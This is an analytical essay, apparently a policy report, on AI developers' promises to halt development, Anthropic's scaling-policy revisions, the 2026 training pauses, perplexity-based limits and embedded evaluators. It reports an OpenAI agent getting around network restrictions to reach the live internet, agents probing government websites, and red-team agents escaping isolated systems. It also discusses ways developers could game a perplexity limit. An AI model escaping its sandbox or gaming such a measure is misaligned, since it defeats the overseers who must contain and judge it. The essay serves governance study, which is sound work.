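Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce the danger by merging. OpenAI promised something similar in its Charter, published in April 2018. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, the company would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

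Developers normally cite careless rivals as their reason to continue, but under OpenAI's promise a careful rival would be a reason to stop. Stopping would leave the leader with one fewer competitor and less need to hurry. But OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival shared its values and cared enough about safety, so it could avoid stopping by finding fault with whoever was ahead.

It is unclear whether the clause still applies. The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign over OpenAI's restructuring, suggests that the promise survived along with the rest of the Charter. But OpenAI published new principles on 26 April 2026 (Altman 2026, *Our principles*), and these don't mention stepping aside, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. This omission doesn't formally withdraw the promise, so the clause may still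 be officially in effect.

The Charter's plan was for OpenAI to put its efforts behind one leading project. OpenAI's more recent statements fit that plan poorly. In the November post, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they want many companies to succeed, "rather than a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner", according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. A respectable reason to abandon the Charter's plan is that it could concentrate enormous power in a single company.

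In the same post, OpenAI made a promise that may be stronger. It said it would give up on superintelligence altogether rather than cause people to lose control of their future by building it, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment. Taken literally, this would require OpenAI to stop if it could find no way to keep people in control, even if rivals continued. But the post gives no test for deciding when that point has been reached.

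### What the employees asked for

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement about a problem that no single company could solve. They wrote that the world lacks "the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan.

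Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause, but wanted the option of one later. Nolan adds that, according to experts, the companies want neutral, government-backed rules because a company that slowed down alone could fall behind less cautious rivals.

John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and later started the laboratory Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms", Gold reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. This fits the game well, because a company that knows the others are worried too has more reason to expect them to accept a shared pause. Schulman also wanted the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government became involved.

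Signatures are weak evidence of what a company would do, however. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also be glad to see everyone pause, and would sign the same statement while planning to race. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the statement, but doing so required little of them. Admitting outside evaluators or stopping a training run is better evidence, because a company that only intended to race would have less reason to do either.

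### Replies from Washington and Beijing

In September Amodei asked governments to join in. He described three possible agreements with China, from easiest to hardest: a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons; tests before release; and a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves. ABC News quotes him arguing that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent.

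President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto. Leavy (2026) agreed with him in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Alberto reports that China also dismissed the proposal, calling it a "Cold War playbook", and that the state newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to curb China's AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

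The Chinese suspicion has some basis. Amodei's plan combines an offer of cooperation with restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Indian Express reports that he does not want any slowdown to let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. The Chinese government could reasonably doubt that the other side wants parity. Amodei could answer that without the restrictions, China might use an American slowdown to catch up.

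By November, the American and Chinese governments had made a little progress. In his second essay, Amodei welcomes a hotline between them for reporting AI incidents, and a White House accord that supports steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. Neither slows development, but both could help with assurance.

In his remark, Trump treats winning alone as the best outcome, as in the version of the game where it is worth 4. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities a country would have to lead in to win, by how much and for how long, and how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make every other source of national strength irrelevant. If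 the United States would not control it, winning alone is worth much less than Trump supposes, and each government would have its own reason to pause once it could trust the other to do the same.

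## How developers' promises to halt have held up

AI offers few precedents for any future agreement between governments to pause, and most of them are promises by companies. Anthropic has the longest record. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, included a promise to halt. The company has since revised the policy eight times, and it removed the promise in the fourth revision.

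### Anthropic's promise from 2023 to 2026

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which required stricter safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build more capable models faster than it could meet the safety requirements for their level. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes this passage, which one employee pointed out was in big bold type on the second page.

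The escape clause was narrow and would not have covered a competitor that was merely careless. As Williams and Freund describe it, Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's example was a case where a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and where AI would help to stop it.

Version 2.0, in October 2024, made the clause much wider, so that an ordinary competitor could release Anthropic from its promise. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. By Mowshowitz's account, the other developer also had to pose a serious risk to the world, and the justification was that Anthropic would then add little risk. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in making the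 case for regulation to the US government.

Anthropic relaxed its testing rules in the same revision. Anthropic itself reported that in the first year it had finished one round of tests three days late, had left some basic techniques out of others, and had not designed the tests in one field to establish the sixfold safety buffer it had promised. The lapses were small, and the company judged that they posed minimal risk. But it dealt with two of them partly by lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six and replacing the buffer with a more general requirement.

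Two minor revisions followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had built models at the level below. In May, the same month it first put ASL-3 safeguards into effect, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic said the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, not from a few employees stealing the model. That argument is plausible, but the change also relaxed a standard just before Anthropic had to meet it.

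Anthropic dropped its promise to halt on 24 February 2026. Version 2.2 of its policy had called the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. In version 3.0, Anthropic removed that sentence and divided its safety measures into plans that it expected to carry out whatever others did and recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic had previously promised strong safeguards and reserved the right to weaken them if competitors did not keep up, but now promises weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

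The change affected the company's future obligations. Most importantly, protecting model weights against state-backed thieves became a recommendation instead of a commitment. The company did not lower any safeguard already in place.

On 2 April, Anthropic added a clarification that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought a pause appropriate. The company described this as a minor change and said it had always had this freedom. That is correct, since a company can stop its own work whether or not a policy says so. However, outsiders cannot hold Anthropic to a pause that it is free to make but has not promised.

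### What can still require Anthropic to delay

The latest revision, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. Its first appendix still contains three promises that depend on what competitors do.

| Scenario | What Anthropic must have clear or strong evidence of | What it promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | No competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model like the one it has or is about to have | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
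| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that it has contained the risk | To reduce risk at least as much as those competitors | Yes, until it has done so |
| General upleveling | A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

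Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether a scenario applies. It therefore has no duty to delay when it can't tell, although it promises to use its best judgement.

Both of the scenarios that require delay also depend on the definition of "highly capable", which Anthropic has revised twice since February. In version 3.0, it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that this meant progress in AI's abilities, not researchers' productivity. The current definition is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, or is about to, for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. In Anthropic's example, if a normal year multiplies effective computing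 power by 9, a year at double speed multiplies it by 81.

Under the July revision, progress that is steady or slowing does not count as a doubling, even if it would be far slower without AI. Suppose progress would have fallen to a third of its earlier pace without AI, but AI keeps it at that earlier pace. AI would then account for two-thirds of all progress without meeting this part of the definition. Anthropic excludes such cases because it wants to detect the start of a runaway process, and steady progress doesn't look like one. But a company in that position would already depend on AI for most of its advances, which is much of what people fear about recursive self-improvement.

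Cotra concluded this year that AI had already passed Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration. If that is correct, then under the wording of Anthropic's promise, whether it must delay now depends only on evidence about its competitors.

### Anthropic's reasons for withdrawing the promise

Anthropic's main reason was the argument from rivals. Its other reason was that the old policy discouraged the company from declaring that a model had reached a high threshold, since that finding would have required very expensive safeguards or a pause.

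One threshold in Anthropic's earlier policy was a model that could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher working remotely. If a model reached it, the company had to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but admitted that this was becoming hard to establish with confidence and that the judgement was more subjective than it would have liked. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one and removed the obligation.

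Nothing suggests that Anthropic's determination was dishonest, and the company still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do when ruling out the threshold became difficult. But the question was close and subjective, and one answer would have been much more burdensome for Anthropic. The company gave the less burdensome answer and then dropped the question from its policy. Both critics and defenders of the new policy can cite this, because it shows that the old policy gave Anthropic a real incentive to reach that answer, and that the company responded by removing the consequence rather than letting somebody else decide.

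Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, said the company had "misjudged what the environment would look like" because it had expected more progress on policy and coordination by 2026. He argued that the new commitments still had some value because they made Anthropic's risks and safeguards easier for outsiders to check.

### Whether staff had described it as binding

The harshest criticism was about what Anthropic's employees had said about the policy while it was in force. When a critic complained that the 2023 text did not make clear when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions "are very clear" and called such objections "exceedingly lazy takes". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. Some said they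 were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers, but version 3.0 turned that protection into a recommendation.

Hubinger has since maintained that he was only describing where the policy set its thresholds, and had not said that they would never change. This is literally consistent with what he wrote, and the policy always allowed for revision. He had also cited Anthropic's commitment to define, by the time it reached ASL-3, the conditions for halting after that level. Anthropic gave up the general form of that commitment in March 2025.

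Habryka's evidence for the private conversations is his own memory of them, and he makes an exception for Karnofsky, who he thinks was consistently more cautious. But Williams and Freund, who are much more sympathetic to Anthropic, similarly conclude that the company gave the impression that its promise to pause was binding and did not correct that impression. A company has some responsibility for a generous reading of its promise when that reading brings it recruits and goodwill from people who worry about AI. Mowshowitz points to a similar earlier case, in which many people had understood from employees that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI's abilities. When it did, they learned that it had never promised not to.

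Few of these critics wanted Anthropic to keep the promise for its own sake. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought the company was right to abandon it, but argued that people who break promises should still be held to account. Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its word, then advised readers to treat its new commitments as statements of intent. Yudkowsky took some satisfaction in never having believed the policy. Habryka had set up a prediction market on whether Anthropic's commitments would ever force it to pause, and the market's probability had fallen to about zero.

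#### Three ways out

Williams and Freund, who are researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, compared three things that Anthropic could have done:

1. Keep the promise and actually pause when safeguards were not ready. In the company's view, it would then have fallen behind and lost its ability to do safety research.
2. Keep the promise and use the escape clause when the time came. This would have given the company a reason to argue that it added little risk even when it added a lot.
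3. Drop the promise openly, explain why, and add other measures, such as regular public reports on risk.

They preferred that Anthropic openly drop its promise to halt. Their first reaction to the new policy had been rather negative, and they still thought it made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They were less worried than others partly because they had never expected the company to pause.

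The comparison is fair to the options Anthropic considered, but it leaves out at least one. The company could have kept the promise and let an outside body decide when the escape clause applied, which would have removed most of its incentive to misjudge how much risk it was adding. Williams and Freund do suggest smaller commitments that Anthropic could have made whatever its rivals did, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or a board vote before it deployed its most capable models. They also note that if acting alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage, Anthropic should, by its own reasoning, campaign harder for regulation. Amodei partly did so in November, when he proposed legislation.

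### Promises that are easy to make and expensive to keep

A company can make a promise in good faith and later have good reason to break it, because the plan that was best when it made the promise may no longer be best when the time comes to carry it out. Economists call this time inconsistency. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, who analysed the problem in 1977, gave the example of a flood plain. A government that wants nobody to live there announces that it will never build dams. If people build houses there anyway, the government will prefer building the dams to letting the houses flood. People who foresee this ignore the announcement and build.

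The same thing can happen with a promise to halt. In an example with invented figures, a promise immediately brings a company 10 units of benefit in trust, recruits and goodwill from regulators. There is a 10% chance that the company will ever face the conditions for halting. If it does, it will lose 60 units by halting, or 20 units of reputation by refusing.

A company that fully intends to keep its promise expects to gain 10 − (0.1 × 60) = 4 units when it signs, so it can sign sincerely. If the promise falls due, the company already has the 10 units and will lose 60 by halting or 20 by not halting, so it breaks the promise. Anyone who worked through that later choice in advance would have given the company little credit for signing.

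Halting also tends to become more expensive after a developer promises to do it. When Anthropic made its promise in 2023, OpenAI had stronger models and Anthropic had much less business to lose. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and by the end of the month the company was worth around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A halt that took 1% off that value would cost shareholders $13 billion, whereas the largest fine for one violation under California's law is $1 million.

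Companies sometimes abandon a promise because they have learned something that makes keeping it bad for everyone, rather than because of time inconsistency. Anthropic argues that this is what happened in its case. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the company could have foreseen its grounds for withdrawing when it made the promise. Anthropic could have foreseen competition in 2023. It knew that others were building similar models, considered when their conduct should release it from its promise, and chose a much narrower exception than the one it now relies on. The lack of regulation is a better excuse, because many people expected more of it. Time inconsistency and new information probably both played a part, and Anthropic itself may not be able to separate them.

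Anthropic also withdrew the promise before it fell due. Mowshowitz thinks this showed more integrity than silently breaking it later, and for an honest company it clearly did. It probably also provoked less anger, because a company that abandons a promise while its newest model is demonstrably dangerous will face far more anger than one that withdraws it at a quiet time. A developer that expects to break a promise therefore has a reason to withdraw it early, so outsiders should not be reassured by how few developers have broken one when it fell due.

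The usual way to make someone keep a promise is to remove their option to break it later. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to release him. Anthropic's employees used this image, and it was the right one, but the company kept the power to change its own commitments. Under its policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

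Another remedy is to promise less. With the same invented figures, a company would keep a promise to stop for two weeks, because it would lose 5 units by stopping and 20 by breaking the promise. If small promises fall due often, they also give outsiders a record to judge. OpenAI adopted a small promise in August 2026. Forlini reports that its monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour by a model in training, and that staff must pause the run immediately if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is more exact than anything in Anthropic's 2023 promise, and OpenAI would lose very little by following it once.

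### Twelve frameworks compared

Anthropic was unusual in how much it promised. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues graded twelve developers' published frameworks against 65 criteria, which covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. One criterion was about putting development on hold, the part of a policy that would matter most if a company's safeguards failed. Four developers scored 50% on it and the other eight scored 25% or less.

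These scores measure companies' written policies and don't guarantee how the companies will act. A company may stop when something goes wrong even if its policy is vague, or it may rewrite a clear policy. At least two of the twelve documents have changed since the study came out. Anthropic rewrote its policy two months later, and Meta replaced its framework in April. Anthropic would presumably score worse on this criterion now, since its policy no longer contains the promise to halt. Meta's score is harder to guess because its new framework is vaguer than the old one in one passage about stopping and stricter in another.

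### The delays of 2026

Three times in the second half of 2026, a leading developer stopped or delayed some of its own training for safety reasons. The first was OpenAI's two-week pause in August, after the Hugging Face attack. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them for weaknesses by attacking them, and extend its monitoring.

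The next stop came in September, after an OpenAI agent got around network restrictions on the 20th during a training exercise in which it was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI's safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to run, had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. According to the company's statement in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, it first stopped the affected run. It then decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all tool use by them, until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further.

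KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* adds that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed it was reviewing other incidents from the summer, in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. The company expected to have to "hit pause" again.

OpenAI restarted training on 1 October after what it called an 11-day pause, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That count starts on 20 September, when OpenAI had stopped only one run. It announced the wider pause on 25 September, so that part seems to have lasted about six days. In the meantime, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped from isolated systems, moved between others and reached the live internet, and the company repaired the flaws they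 had used. On 23 October, three weeks after the restart, OpenAI told the public that training had resumed, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

On 30 November Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model from November to January. Scripps News reports that he called this a proactive step and not a response to any incident or danger. Anthropic is using the six weeks to move technical staff to safety, security and alignment, and to set up computing systems that better protect model weights against theft. It also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses newly trained models in research on their successors.

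| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November to January |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | The start of pre-training for the next model, and the general release of new advanced models |
| What continued | Smaller training runs, other research and customer products | Work on less capable models | Sales of existing models, and other research |
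| How long | Two weeks, and longer for the largest planned run | 11 days for one run, probably about six for the rest | Six weeks for pre-training |
| Did a written threshold trigger it? | Perhaps | No | No |

The August pause is the closest any developer has come to keeping a written promise to halt, because OpenAI's policy required a stop at the Critical level and Astra might have reached it. But OpenAI halted only part of its development, and it explained the pause mainly as time to raise its security standards. On a strict reading of the policy, this was less than the company had promised. The policy could also be read as requiring nothing for a model that only might be at the Critical level, in which case OpenAI did more than it had promised.

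In September the trigger was a failed assumption in a safety case, which is a sensible reason to stop but not one of the capability thresholds in OpenAI's policy. Anthropic's delay had no trigger. The company put off a major training run nine months after withdrawing its promise to do so, using the freedom to pause that it had spelled out in April. This is some evidence for Karnofsky's view that a developer can act cautiously without a rigid promise. Without a trigger, though, nobody can tell from the policy when Anthropic will next pause.

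#### What the delays cost

OpenAI said delaying had a real competitive cost, and Amodei referred to "costly delays", but neither company published a figure. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the monitoring OpenAI introduced in the summer adds about 20% to the computing power used during development.

Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). This is some evidence against the fear that a lone pause would ruin a company, though share prices move for many reasons, and investors may have thought that six weeks would make little difference. Lifland's estimate that a delay of this kind puts off dangerous capabilities by two or three days if research continues gives that view some support. Mowshowitz promised in April to admit publicly that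 he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost to itself. A six-week delay that investors welcomed probably doesn't meet those conditions.

Developers have also taken smaller steps. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), OpenAI postponed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra to have more time to meet its safety criteria, and Anthropic temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access. OpenAI nevertheless released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

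This record fits the theory of time inconsistency. Developers have been willing to stop for days or weeks, when they lost little by stopping and an incident had just embarrassed them or their industry. Some promises could require a company to stop for years. Anthropic withdrew its broadest such promise, and neither OpenAI's rule for the Critical level nor Anthropic's two remaining duties to delay has yet led to a halt of that length. Three delays at two companies are too few to establish a pattern, and no developer has yet faced a long halt that it had promised and could not easily escape.

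### Two new promises

On 30 November 2026 the leaders of both companies published new promises a few hours apart. Amodei wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and added in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

| Part of the promise | Anthropic | OpenAI |
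|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Anthropic | OpenAI, which thinks every frontier laboratory should be willing to promise the same |
| Which work it covers | Apparently all of its AI development | Superintelligence only |
| What triggers it | Anthropic comes to believe that it isn't possible to build AI safely | Building superintelligence would mean that people lose control of their future |
| What must stop, and until when | Development, for an unstated period | The building of superintelligence, for good |
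| Who judges | Anthropic | Nobody named, so in practice OpenAI |
| What releases the company | Nothing stated, though it could change its mind again | Nothing stated |
| What follows a breach | Nothing stated | Nothing stated |

Both promises are stronger in one respect than anything in the companies' formal policies, because neither contains an exception for competitors. On a literal reading, each company would stop even if every rival carried on. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's policy, which says the company can't commit to acting alone. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic's promise, a sentence in brackets in an essay, did not go through the same drafting as the policy. If Anthropic means it, the obvious next step would be to add it to the next version of the policy. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the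 company also plans a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January, which could include the promise too.

The triggers are much weaker than the one Anthropic gave up. In 2023 it promised to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. That could happen at any time, and staff could check for it against a list. Now Anthropic would have to conclude that safety is impossible before pausing. A company can fail to make its present model safe, see no solution for years, and still believe that a solution exists. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei explains neither why he thinks AI can be built safely nor how Anthropic would find out if he was wrong.

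OpenAI's trigger is an improvement because it depends on what happens in the world rather than on someone's state of mind. But people might not discover that they had lost control until after a company had built the system, so the promise needs an earlier sign that control is weakening. OpenAI begins to provide one in its accompanying proposal to limit how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI thinks society should decide how far superintelligence should be allowed to go, but leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

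OpenAI's promise also covers less, because the company could train ever more capable models without breaking it as long as none counted as superintelligence. Its leaders argue, however, that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand.

Both promises would apply when halting would be most expensive. A company about to build superintelligence would have spent more and be worth more than ever before, and it might believe that a rival was weeks behind. It would have to decide on its own, probably on disputed evidence, that the work should stop.

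That moment may be near. Exame, citing an Axios investigation, reports that employees of both companies described unreleased models that were more capable than anything on sale and harder to control in tests. Some of the people involved were discussing whether to stop training stronger models, but neither company has announced a halt. Anthropic's 2023 wording would have required a pause if a model became too capable for its safeguards. Under Amodei's sentence, the company could accept everything those employees say and still continue, as long as it believed that safe AI was possible.

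## Who could verify and enforce a halt

Under the promises of 30 November, OpenAI and Anthropic would each decide for themselves when to stop. To hold a developer to a halt, outsiders would have to measure whether a model has crossed the threshold, check that the work has stopped, and penalise a company that carries on. Success at one of these tasks doesn't help much with the others. An inspector who can see every chip in a data centre still can't tell whether a model has crossed the threshold, and a regulator can't fine a company for a training run that nobody has found.

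### Measuring: limits based on perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a common measure of progress. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about text it has not seen, so a lower figure is better.

To calculate log-perplexity, testers take the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, reverse its sign and average the results. If a model gave the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the values are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the log-perplexity is their average, 0.77. The perplexity is *e* to the power of 0.77, or about 2.2, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens each time.

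GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's internal code, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The differences look small, with the three values corresponding to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the right token. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability reaches about 50%, but he doesn't know what they will be.

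He wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before anyone exceeds it, such as developing a successor to the current method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning. He set neither the limit nor a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

Suppose developers chose a log-perplexity of 0.70 as the limit. They can track log-perplexity throughout a pre-training run, so a company could stop at 0.71 without first working out what the model could do. Few capability thresholds can be applied that early. Log-perplexity also reflects better training methods, which a limit on computing power misses. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that a METR employee made roughly this point in a personal capacity.

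On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied that pre-training loss (log-perplexity) is not enough on its own. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures he used for four OpenAI models, along with their scores on an index of general capability.

| Model | Pre-training loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
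| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed on a pre-training loss limit of 0.89, GPT-4.5 would have broken it and o3 would not, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pre-training loss, a weakness Pachocki had listed himself. Kaplan added that a limit on pre-training alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward may teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals.

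Kaplan also warned that developers could game the measure. They could change the tokens, for instance. In the three-token example, the values add up to 2.30. If the developer divided the same text into two longer tokens and the model predicted it equally well, the average would rise from 0.77 to 1.15, and a model that had passed the limit would appear to be well within it. Dividing by the number of characters instead would prevent this. But a developer could also exclude the kind of text used in the test from its training data, and only someone who could inspect the data would know. OpenAI's test text is its private code, so rivals can't run the same test unless OpenAI shares it.

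Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including benchmarks of the finished model and direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring. For example, developers could agree to stop if the loss fell below 0.89 or the capability score rose above 145. Both GPT-4.5 and o3 would have triggered this rule. But the score condition would take effect late, because a model has a meaningful score only after post-training.

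### Checking: why training is easier to hide than missile silos

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos by satellite. Silos were large, took a long time to build and had only one purpose. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that in 1987 the two countries went further and let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites.

A large data centre is easy to see, but it looks much the same from outside whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A developer that halted training would still want to keep its chips running to serve customers. Reinforcement learning makes the two uses even harder to tell apart, because much of the work consists of a model attempting tasks, as it also does for customers.

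A training run can also use only a small part of a company's computing power. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. If each chip manages 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 100,000 chips need about 12 days to perform 10²⁶. A company with a million chips could use a tenth of them for the run and the rest to serve customers. It could also restart a paused run from a saved copy almost immediately, whereas an army that had demolished a missile silo would have to build another.

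Outsiders therefore need access to the machines, or at least to reliable records of what the machines are doing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed international agreement would provide this by putting chips in monitored facilities. Embedded evaluators are currently the closest thing to inspectors.

### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI. In October it gave six METR staff members roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have, along with office space and company computers, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic employees may share other information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment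 risk, Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports.

METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

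In September Sam Altman promised that evaluators at OpenAI would also have employee-like access. On 16 November the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes all four but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Apollo has a team of six inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that it declined.

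If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams. OpenAI answered that such evaluations have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

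These limits matter more for checking a halt than for assessing a model. METR's work at OpenAI concentrates on the largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An assessor who studies one run can't tell whether engineers have started another. To confirm a halt, evaluators would need to see every job on every cluster the company owns or rents, and to question the people who operate those clusters. METR's access at Anthropic may be broad enough for this, and METR probably wouldn't need to know the models' architecture to do it.

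Even with good access, evaluators can struggle to read everything. The three outside researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

#### Why they cannot order a halt

Embedded evaluators can look, warn and publish, but their agreements give them no power to stop anything. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that bank supervision relies on three things the evaluators lack. The bank can't stop paying a supervisor who disagrees with it. The supervisor has a known series of steps, from a question to a warning to an order. And the supervisor can ultimately act, for example by blocking a dividend or freezing a product.

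One proposal would let an independent team stop a short, published list of activities, including starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, and letting agents operate outside a sealed test environment. All participating laboratories would pay into a common fund for the team, so that none directly paid its own supervisor. To avoid penalising the first laboratories to sign, the power to stop training would take effect only after a set number had agreed to it.

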